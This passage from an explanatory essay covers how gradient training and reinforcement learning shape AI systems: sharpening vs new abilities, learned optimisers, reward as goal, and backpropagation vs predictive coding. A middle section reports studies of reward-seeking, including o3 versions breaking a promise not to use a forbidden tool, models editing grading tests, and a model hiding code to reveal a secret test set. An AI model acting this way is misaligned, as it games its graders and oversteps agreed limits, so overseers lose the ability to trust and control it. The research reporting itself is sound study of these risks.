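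Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached the opposite conclusion after training models for longer on more varied tasks. The trained models outperformed the base models over a wide range of k, and solved some problems that the base models could not solve no matter how many attempts they had.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, showed how both results could be right. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Pass@128 did rise on longer problems, by up to 42 points, when the models practised just beyond what they could do reliably, on problems with 11 to 14 operations that the base model could occasionally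 solve. This practice even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

The most common reinforcement learning method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first showing the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems near the edge of its ability. After three rounds of these demonstrations and reinforcement learning, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was 9.8 points above the base models on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. But reinforcement learning didn't discover the new ideas unaided, because the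 teacher supplied them.

Rewarding partial progress is another way to create a training signal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest problem that a model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right final answer raised this to 10.2%. Rewarding progress through five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and some of the solutions combined steps in ways that the researchers' own solution had not. This shows that reinforcement learning can build up a solution that the model rarely produced before. However, the researchers tested only one problem, and they had to know how to solve it before they could reward the steps.

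Whether training gives models new abilities also depends on what counts as new. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that adding two-part problems to the training raised a small model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, likewise found that models learned to combine familiar arithmetic steps in ways they had never practised. New methods are much rarer. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught some models one method for solving arithmetic puzzles and others two. Reinforcement learning took the models with two methods to at least 95% accuracy, mainly because they learned which method suited which puzzle. The models with one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, and no model invented a new one. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near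 zero on most problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy.

In the broadest check, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) compared 20 released models with their base models. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from more often solving problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions. The sample included a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain in physics at its usual token limit came from finishing within that limit.

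The dispute has narrowed since February 2026, when the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* called it unresolved. Rewarding only correct final answers mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. It can also add to them when the practice problems are slightly too hard for the model, and partial credit or a little teaching can help the model learn from harder problems. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

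Sharpening also differs from making a model more confident in what it already tends to say. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) reports that raising confidence in this way gave limited gains in three small models, while rewarding success at the task gave larger and steadier ones.

Sharpening may be enough to make AI systems better than people at steering outcomes. Suppose a base model designs a working pump in one attempt out of 256, and training makes it succeed nearly every time. The base model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in a few thousand attempts, so training hardly changes pass@k for k that large. But measured against the base model, the trained model scores almost 8 bits per attempt. If a model's best rare attempts are better than anything people produce, making them routine takes it past people without adding any ability in the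 pass@k sense. AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, so their output isn't limited to what people had already worked out, whichever stage of training was responsible.

### The limits on human ability

AISafety.info, a website that introduces the risks of AI, argues that people are only the first generally intelligent system that worked. Evolution can't plan ahead, and there is no reason to expect its first success to be close to the best design, just as the first powered aeroplane was nowhere near the fastest possible one. Evolution also had to fit the brain into a skull that could pass through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

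The length of a human life also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 4.7 billion tokens in 80 years. Reading the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on would take more than 60 such lifetimes.

These facts are good evidence that better optimisers than people are possible, but they don't show how much better, or that gradient training can find them. Size alone is clearly not enough to make a better optimiser, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Evolution did extremely well on energy efficiency, at least, since a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, less than many light bulbs.

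### Speed, hardware and copies

Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. As AISafety.info explains, a computer could therefore do the same thinking in a millionth of the time, finishing a year's work in about half a minute, though it would need a million times the computing power per second. Running many copies is easier, because training a large model takes so much computing power that the same machines can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it.

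The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers copying the decisive advantage of digital systems. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computation with what he calls mortal computation. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own cells, so it is lost when the brain dies. People can pass it on only by teaching, which is slow. A digital model is a list of numbers that gives the same results on any suitable computer. This takes much more energy and precisely made chips, but the knowledge can survive the loss of the machine, and thousands of copies can learn from different data at once.

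The copies pool their learning by averaging their weight changes. Suppose two copies of the ice cream model both have a = 2. One is trained on a day's sales that call for raising a by 0.6, and the other on a day's sales that call for raising it by 0.2. Both raise a by the average, 0.4, to 2.4, so each copy's new value reflects both days' sales even though it was trained on only one.

Copies of a trained model can share far more information with each other than people can. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. People mostly share knowledge by talking, and the lecture notes *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation* put a sentence at about 100 bits. A trillion bits is therefore 10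 billion sentences, which would take roughly 1,600 years of non-stop talking at one sentence every five seconds.

The comparison exaggerates the practical gap, because a bit of weight change is less useful than a bit of well-chosen speech. "The bridge is closed" may be all a driver needs to know. Developers already use pooling to spread a training run over thousands of chips, but it is much less common once a model is in use. The weights of most deployed copies stay fixed, so what one copy learns from a user doesn't reach the others. Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes, and a vote among them can't correct those, just as a vote among the chess players couldn't avoid a trap that most of them fell for.

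Machines may gain a further advantage by editing their own code or speeding up AI research, but training must first give them the ability to do so.

### From many tasks to steering events

AISafety.info expects a system with all these advantages to far outperform people in science, engineering, persuasion, and economic and military strategy. This is plausible if large goals are made up of smaller tasks, since doing each task better should raise the chance of reaching the goal. One objection is that success depends less on intelligence than on qualities such as determination. AISafety.info answers that training can also improve determination and any other mental trait that helps.

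A bigger difficulty is that one weak skill can outweigh many strong ones. Suppose opening a restaurant takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system has a 99% chance at each of 19 steps, such as planning the menu and the accounts, but only a 20% chance of persuading a wary landlord to sign the lease. A person has a 95% chance at each of the 19 and a 90% chance with the landlord. The AI system is better at 19 of the 20 steps, yet it has a 17% chance of opening the restaurant, while the person has a 34% chance. If the AI system can hire that person to deal with the landlord, its chance rises to 74%. So how much a system gains from being better at most tasks depends on which tasks remain and whether it can get help with them.

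Skill at each step is also not enough, because someone has to decide which steps to take. They have to keep working towards the restaurant for months, notice that the lease has fallen through and look for other premises. A person can do this and hand the separate tasks to an AI system, but then the person and the system together are the optimiser. To out-optimise people by itself, the AI system would also have to pursue the goal by itself, and being good at every task doesn't guarantee that it will.

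## Does training by optimisation produce a system that optimises?

Optimisation can produce something that pursues a goal or something that doesn't. Engineers compare many designs for a bottle cap and keep one that holds the water in. The finished cap does its job reliably without comparing anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the bottle cap to distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for.

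"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This definition is stricter than one based on outcomes, because it depends on how the system works. Take two navigation devices for the same town. One stores a table with the right turn for every junction and destination. The other stores a map and compares routes each time. Only the second is an optimiser in the strict sense, although both give the same directions until a street closes. The second device can then delete the street from its map and find another route. A trained network could work like either device, or partly like both.

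### When training favours a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues set out several conditions that might lead training to produce a learned optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The main one is variety in the situations the system meets. Training can give the system a good rule of thumb for each kind of situation if there are only a few, but a general ability to plan may work better if there are a great many.

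They express this in a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, and there are N situations, each needing its own response. Building a planner that contributes x bits in whatever situation it meets costs f(x) bits. The rest goes into habits and has to be divided among all the situations, so each one gets:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and a planner that contributes 10 bits uses 600 of it. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits per situation, while the remaining habits and the planner together provide 40 + 10 = 50. With 100 situations, habits alone provide 10 bits per situation, and the combination provides 4 + 10 = 14. Adding the planner is better when there are more than 60 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that no two situations have anything in common. Real situations often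 do, so a single habit can serve for many of them, and it may take much more variety than the model suggests before a planner is worth adding.

A second condition is pressure towards simple solutions. A list of turns through a long maze takes more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so training that favours compact solutions might find the general method even if it used only one maze. A third condition is that the task involves people. People plan, so a model that predicts them well may need some machinery for planning, which it could use for other purposes. This applies directly to language models, since people wrote most of their training text.

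Other conditions make learned optimisers less likely. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at Tic-Tac-Toe, so a planner would add nothing. Limited computing time favours learned rules of thumb over planning. Gradient training also changes a model in small steps, so it may never produce a planner if a partial planner performs no better than none. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that rules of thumb suited many models of the time, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Since then, language models that write out long reasoning before they answer have shifted some of that computation from training to use. The written text also lets them store intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues had expected to favour search.

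If training does produce a learned optimiser, its goal may differ from the training target. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent could learn to head for doors or for red things, and it would earn the same reward in training either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent that had learned to head for red things would go skilfully to the chair. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behaviour didn't match the training target, but that doesn't necessarily make it a learned optimiser, because running to the right could be a mere habit.

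### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that are often both called optimisers. A selection process can try many options, compare them and keep the best, while a control process has only one course of events and can't go back. A training run is close to pure selection, because developers can discard a bad version of a model and return to an earlier one. Someone opening a restaurant is mostly doing control, because they can't go back to before they signed the lease and see how another building would have worked out.

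Good control doesn't always require selection. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, without comparing possible futures. But a controller can also use selection, as when a driver compares three routes before setting off. Yudkowsky's measure in bits fits selection best, since it reflects how many options an outcome beats, while Flint's test of recovery from disturbance fits control.

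Results alone can therefore show that a trained system is a good controller, but not whether it selects among plans to get those results. Finding that out requires looking inside the network or designing a test in which a habit and a plan would lead to different behaviour.

### Search inside trained networks

The simplest learned optimisation researchers have found is in-context learning in small networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) studied the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They first worked out by hand weights that make one simplified layer carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

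The ice cream model shows how this is possible. Suppose the input lists two days, one with 1 hour of sunshine and 3 sales and one with 2 hours and 6 sales, and the task is to predict sales for a day with 3 hours. Starting from a = 0, the slope of the total error is −30, so one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives a = 3 and a prediction of 9 sales. A layer can get the same answer without calculating a. It multiplies each day's sales by that day's hours and by the new day's hours, which gives 9 and 36. It then adds these to get 45 and multiplies by 0.2 to get 9. This kind of layer already works by comparing the new case with each example and adding up the weighted answers.

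Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such networks on many small problems of this kind, without specifying a method for solving them. One-layer networks made almost the same predictions as the hand-built version. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and their behaviour matched a variant that also adjusts the data between steps. These networks therefore run an optimisation procedure that they learned in training. But the procedure only fits a line to numbers and doesn't steer anything in the world. The result also comes from simplified networks, not full language models.

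There is evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They removed its separate search program and studied the network alone, which suggests a move after a single pass through its layers. They chose puzzles where the best move depends on what happens afterwards, and disturbed the network's internal numbers one square at a time. Disturbing the square where the player's following move would land was unusually damaging to the network's choice of current move. In positions where the network favoured one clear line of play, a simple program could also identify that later move from the internal numbers with 92% accuracy. The network therefore uses information about a move two turns away, but it might do this for only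 a few likely lines, which is much less than comparing thousands of them.

The fullest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planner and no simulator to try moves in. They found that, for each square, the network represented which way the agent would later step and which way it would push a box. Over several rounds of internal computation, the network joined these steps and pushes into whole routes, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revised routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network, the agent tended to follow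 it, which shows that these representations guided its moves and were not just a by-product of the network's calculations.

Extra time also helps this kind of agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) describes an agent that sometimes walked in circles before starting on a hard level. The circling made no progress on the puzzle, but it gave the network more rounds of computation. The agent also solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra rounds without requiring it to move, which would not have helped an agent that only followed fixed habits.

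Planning of this sort can also emerge outside neat puzzles. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and survive in large arenas that differed each time. The agents had no planning component, but they developed orderly ways of exploring, a memory for patches of food and implicit planning of future movements. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this behaviour with that of foraging insects and rodents, and could detect it only with methods borrowed from neuroscience, not from the agents' scores alone.

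The clearest published example of a language model planning ahead comes from rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes them. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although the model was trained to predict one token at a time, it had chosen a word to end the line and wrote towards it. This plan covered only one line. A plan for a business would be far longer, and nobody has traced one that long inside a language model.

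These experiments show that gradient training can produce search as well as habits. But the searches are specific to their tasks. The Sokoban agent plans routes for boxes and cannot apply that skill to anything else.

### Does reward become the goal?

Hubinger and colleagues require a learned optimiser to have an objective as well as a search process. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this objective is usually not the reward the system was trained on, although that is the obvious candidate.

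Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising a crisp packet and closing the gripper. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because they played no part in the action. Later the robot may become capable enough to work out that it could press the button itself. By then its behaviour is organised around tidying, and Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and leave the room untidy.

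Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who often care about other things. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training favours the goal of tidying as strongly as the goal of getting reward.

Turner's claim has limits, some of which a later note made explicit. It applies to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without using a model of the world to predict which actions will be rewarded. It is also compatible with trained agents caring about reward to some extent. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. An agent can fall well short of that and still be influenced by the reward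 it expects.

In the main reply in the comments, Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour that policy over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, explained where the advantage comes from. Suppose raters give slightly higher scores to answers that sound confident, so that a model that aims to be correct averages 7.0 and one that aims to please the raters averages 7.2. The difference is small but appears on almost every question, so training keeps pushing the model towards pleasing the raters.

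Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the order of events matters. Early in training, doing the task and earning the reward may be almost perfectly correlated, and the system may come to pursue the task. If it is already capable when that correlation breaks down, it might avoid the experiences that would teach it to pursue reward instead. Byrnes added that other parts of training, such as penalties on complicated solutions, can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

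The disagreement is therefore about how closely the reward matches the intended task and which computations are already present when reinforcement begins, both of which vary between training runs. Turner's robot has no computations about reward for reinforcement to strengthen. A language model may have them, because its pretraining data includes a lot of text about tests, graders and how to get good marks. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation, but hadn't yet analysed it.

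### An experiment on what models track

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is pursuing the task or the reward, because a good grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To separate the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed that belief and observed how the model behaved.

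Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, since a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never describe how an AI system behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

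The two copies then write code, and the measurement is the difference in how often they use double quotation marks. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might conclude that users probably like double quotation marks too, and switch to please them.

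The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gaps changed much less from version to version, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

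In a second test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and 24% of the time if they described the reverse. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time, which suggests that it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

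Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, they identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the method did less well for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded their code, in training run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

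Cheating and reward-seeking are different. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may be applying a habit, with no representation of a grader. Other behaviour is harder to explain as habit. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that weren't, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The Sokoban study provided this kind of evidence for plans, and here it is evidence for something like an objective.

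These results count against a strong reading of Turner's title, at least for language models after long reinforcement learning. They don't show that reward is these models' main goal. In the coding tests, a model could satisfy the grader by changing its quotation marks, without giving up anything else, and in the promise test the grader rewarded finishing the task, which the model may have been inclined to do anyway. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid being changed. The trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and was weaker on two of the four main sets of those tasks.

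### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A possible explanation for the trend is that reward-seeking helps in every kind of task. If 1,000 successful attempts are spread over 10 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind is reinforced about 100 times. If they are spread over 500 kinds, it is reinforced only about twice. But a model that begins every task by working out what the grader will check could have that reasoning reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. Turner's essay also mentioned that tasks as different as mazes and sonnets might all strengthen the same reward-based computations.

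*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start of training can still dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at the start raises the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, makes such arguments more general. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

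Like reward-seeking, reading the instructions carefully and checking one's own work help with almost any task, so variety in the training tasks should strengthen them too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Developers can therefore use the prediction about variety to decide which traits to watch for, but they still have to measure which ones a particular training run has produced.

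Hubinger and colleagues expected that variety in training would also favour planning over habit. If both arguments are right, varied training makes models both better at search and more attentive to graders.

### Habit, search and results

Present systems mix habit and search. Small networks trained on puzzles and board games plan a limited distance ahead, and at least one language model has prepared a rhyme before writing the line. Language models do much of their search over many passes through the network. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries another approach. Each token may come from a trained habit, but over the whole sequence the agent compares options and keeps what works, much as a person can do a long division on paper that they couldn't do in their head. Researchers have not found one fixed goal that governs everything such a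 model does. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, and suggest that a model could reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

A system that relies on habit can, in principle, steer as well as one that searches. If the first navigation device's table also had entries for every possible street closure, it would do as well as the device with the map. Such a table would be impossibly large for a real town, so search is valuable because it can handle combinations of events that no one prepared for. But a search is only as good as its map and scoring, and a planner with an outdated map can do worse than a taxi driver relying on habit. Flint's test of recovery from disturbance works for both kinds of system, so a tester can measure how well a system copes without knowing which kind it is.

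The difference matters more for what a system steers towards. The late version of o3 had the same skills in both halves of the promise test, yet the documents about its grader were enough to raise how often it broke its word from 9% of cases to 87%. Anyone who hands such a system a long project needs to know what it will work towards when no one is grading it, and its scores on graded tasks are poor evidence of that.

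## How does gradient training differ from human learning?

People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, seldom lose it suddenly, and keep learning all their lives. A neural network needs far more data, can lose old skills when it trains on new ones, and usually has its weights fixed before anyone uses it. Buckman lists these contrasts in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* and reports that some AI researchers think they show gradient training can never produce human-level intelligence, while others think they don't matter, because a machine needn't work the way people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

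### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Buckman thinks the contrasts come from comparing the wrong processes, and that gradient descent corresponds to evolution while in-context learning corresponds to human learning. Evolution slowly encoded the experience of many ancestors in DNA, much as pretraining encodes a huge body of text in weights. A person then learns quickly from a stream of experience, as a trained model adapts to its input. If that is right, slow training doesn't count against a language model, just as billions of years of evolution don't count against a child. Buckman admits that the match is imperfect. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and a model at the start of a conversation can already do far more than a newborn.

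Steven Byrnes draws a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-like breadth). Byrnes compares evolution to engineers, the genome to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Byrnes argues that automated search is good at producing programs that need little computing power to run but are extremely complicated, such as an image classifier that must handle every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so trying out millions of them is impractical, but their principles are simple enough for people to work out. Byrnes therefore expects the learning algorithm behind human-level AI to be designed by people, as all the well-known ones were, rather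 than to emerge inside a trained network.

Byrnes also thinks that such a system would have to keep learning while it worked. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard question learns things in the first five minutes that change how they think in the last five. Byrnes writes that a person who couldn't do this would be like an amnesiac, and GPT-3 doesn't learn this way. Later language models partly make up for this with written reasoning, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that much of the learning a hard problem requires can happen in the text rather than in the weights.

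If Buckman is right, AI could outpace people even if gradient descent stays slow, but in-context learning would have to become good enough to do the learning a person does over a lifetime. Byrnes's comparison instead implies that the main obstacle is the learning algorithm itself, and that a better one could come as soon as somebody thinks of it.

The choice of comparison also affects predictions of how suddenly AI might overtake people. Human technology went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the human brain. Some researchers expect a similar jump in AI, which they call a "sharp left turn", once something inside a trained system starts to improve faster than training can improve it.

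Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, everything a brain learns is lost at death, but human culture began to preserve some of it, and Pope attributes the jump to this change. Even at a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. If only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

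AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of learners that they soon delete, so they don't waste learning on that scale. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier training would add far less than culture did for humans. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. But these processes would start from what AI systems can already do, and researchers could study them in advance.

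Pope's argument removes human history as a reason to expect a sudden jump. It describes present AI systems less completely, because they lose most of what they work out in a conversation unless someone saves it. A good way to keep and combine those lessons would do for AI systems some of what culture did for people. The gain would probably be much smaller, because many conversations overlap and none involves a billion steps of learning.

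Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to be disastrous, but their argument doesn't depend on human history repeating itself either. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they stress how much natural selection and gradient descent differ. Natural selection could add only a few bits of information per generation, and everything had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. These limits favoured simple, general solutions. Gradient descent is under much less pressure to find such solutions, because it adjusts billions of weights with every batch of text and can store an enormous number of separate patterns.

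Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a possible reason why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people. Another possible reason is that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, can do at most about 500 calculations in sequence before it produces each token, though it can do more by writing out its reasoning. They call the theory a "wild guess", and by August 2025 they found new models somewhat less shallow. They expect the gap to close eventually, through gradual improvement, better training on long reasoning or a new design. Their expectation counters the claim that differences from evolution will protect people's lead, but it doesn't support the argument that Pope criticised.

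Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to the question of how much human ability is inborn. Replying to CuriousApe11's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes writes that evolution mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to psychologists such as Pinker, who think this learning matters less. If more of human ability is inborn, gradient training has to do more to reach a baby's starting point.

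### How backpropagation assigns credit

Any learner with many connections has to work out which ones to change after a mistake. This is called the credit assignment problem. Neural networks solve it with backpropagation, which calculates the slope for every weight.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. Suppose that the bear's eyes send a signal to a "river" neuron, which passes it on to one neuron that predicts the sound and another that predicts the smell. All three connections have a strength of 1, and so does the signal from the eyes, so both predictions are 1. Today the bear has an injured ear. It smells the salmon as usual (1) but hears nothing (0). Backpropagation would then work like this:

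1. Run the network forwards and store the activity of every neuron, which here is always 1.
2. Compare the predictions with what happened. The smell was right, so its slope is 0. The sound was too high by 1, so the slope of its squared error is 2 × 1 = 2.
3. Multiply the sound's slope by the river neuron's activity. This gives the slope for the sound connection, 2 × 1 = 2.
4. Send the sound's slope back to the river neuron, multiplied by the strength of the sound connection. This gives 2 × 1 = 2. The smell adds nothing.
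5. Multiply that by the signal from the eyes to get the slope for the eye connection, 2 × 1 = 2.
6. Change all the connections together. At a learning rate of 0.1, the eye and sound connections fall to 0.8 and the smell connection stays at 1.

The next time the bear sees the river, it predicts the sound at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is an improvement. But it also predicts the smell at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, although that prediction was right before. Both predictions use the eye connection, so improving the sound prediction made the smell prediction worse. More training would correct this, but the bear might return to the river before then.

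Neuroscientists have doubted since the 1980s that brains could learn this way. Step 4 uses the strength of the sound connection to send a message backwards, but connections between neurons carry signals only one way. The brain would need a separate return connection, and the strengths of the two would have to stay equal while both were changing. The procedure also runs in separate phases, storing the activity from the forward run for later use, whereas a bear keeps seeing while it learns. Something would have to switch the whole network between phases and delay the changes until every connection had its slope. Each neuron would also have to keep two kinds of message separate: its normal activity and its share of the error.

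*Brains and backprop* summarises Hinton's replies to such objections. A neuron could represent its normal signal by how active it is, and its error by how fast that activity is changing. A brain doesn't need a teacher to supply the right answers, since it can try to predict its own sensory input. The return connections may not need to be exact copies of the forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues at DeepMind found that fixed, random return connections could work as well under certain conditions, one of which was that errors kept the right sign. If the bear's return connection had a strength of 0.6, for example, the slope for the eye connection would be 1.2 instead of 2, so the change would be smaller but in the right direction.

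### What brains may do instead

Predictive coding is the best-known alternative to backpropagation. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons signal any mismatch. The network's activity then shifts until the total mismatch is as small as possible. After that, each connection changes based only on information from the neurons around it.

Song and colleagues argue that this shift in activity is why predictive coding networks can learn better. In what they call prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. Earlier researchers saw the shift as an unwanted side effect and tried to suppress it so that predictive coding would more closely resemble backpropagation.

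In the bear's case, the network holds the sound at 0 and the smell at 1 to match what happened. The eyes and the smell pull the river neuron towards 1 and the silence pulls it towards 0, so it settles at 2/3. At that level, the smell connection would predict only 2/3, which is too low, so learning strengthens it and weakens the other two. With a step large enough to lower the sound prediction to 0.65, about as far as backpropagation did, the smell prediction falls only to 0.93, compared with 0.80 under backpropagation.

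Song and colleagues compared the two methods on networks of the same structure, using the best learning rate for each. Prospective configuration learned faster when it was shown one example at a time, and forgot less when it alternated between training on two sets of clothing pictures. It also adapted better when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, and earned more reward in three standard reinforcement learning tasks.

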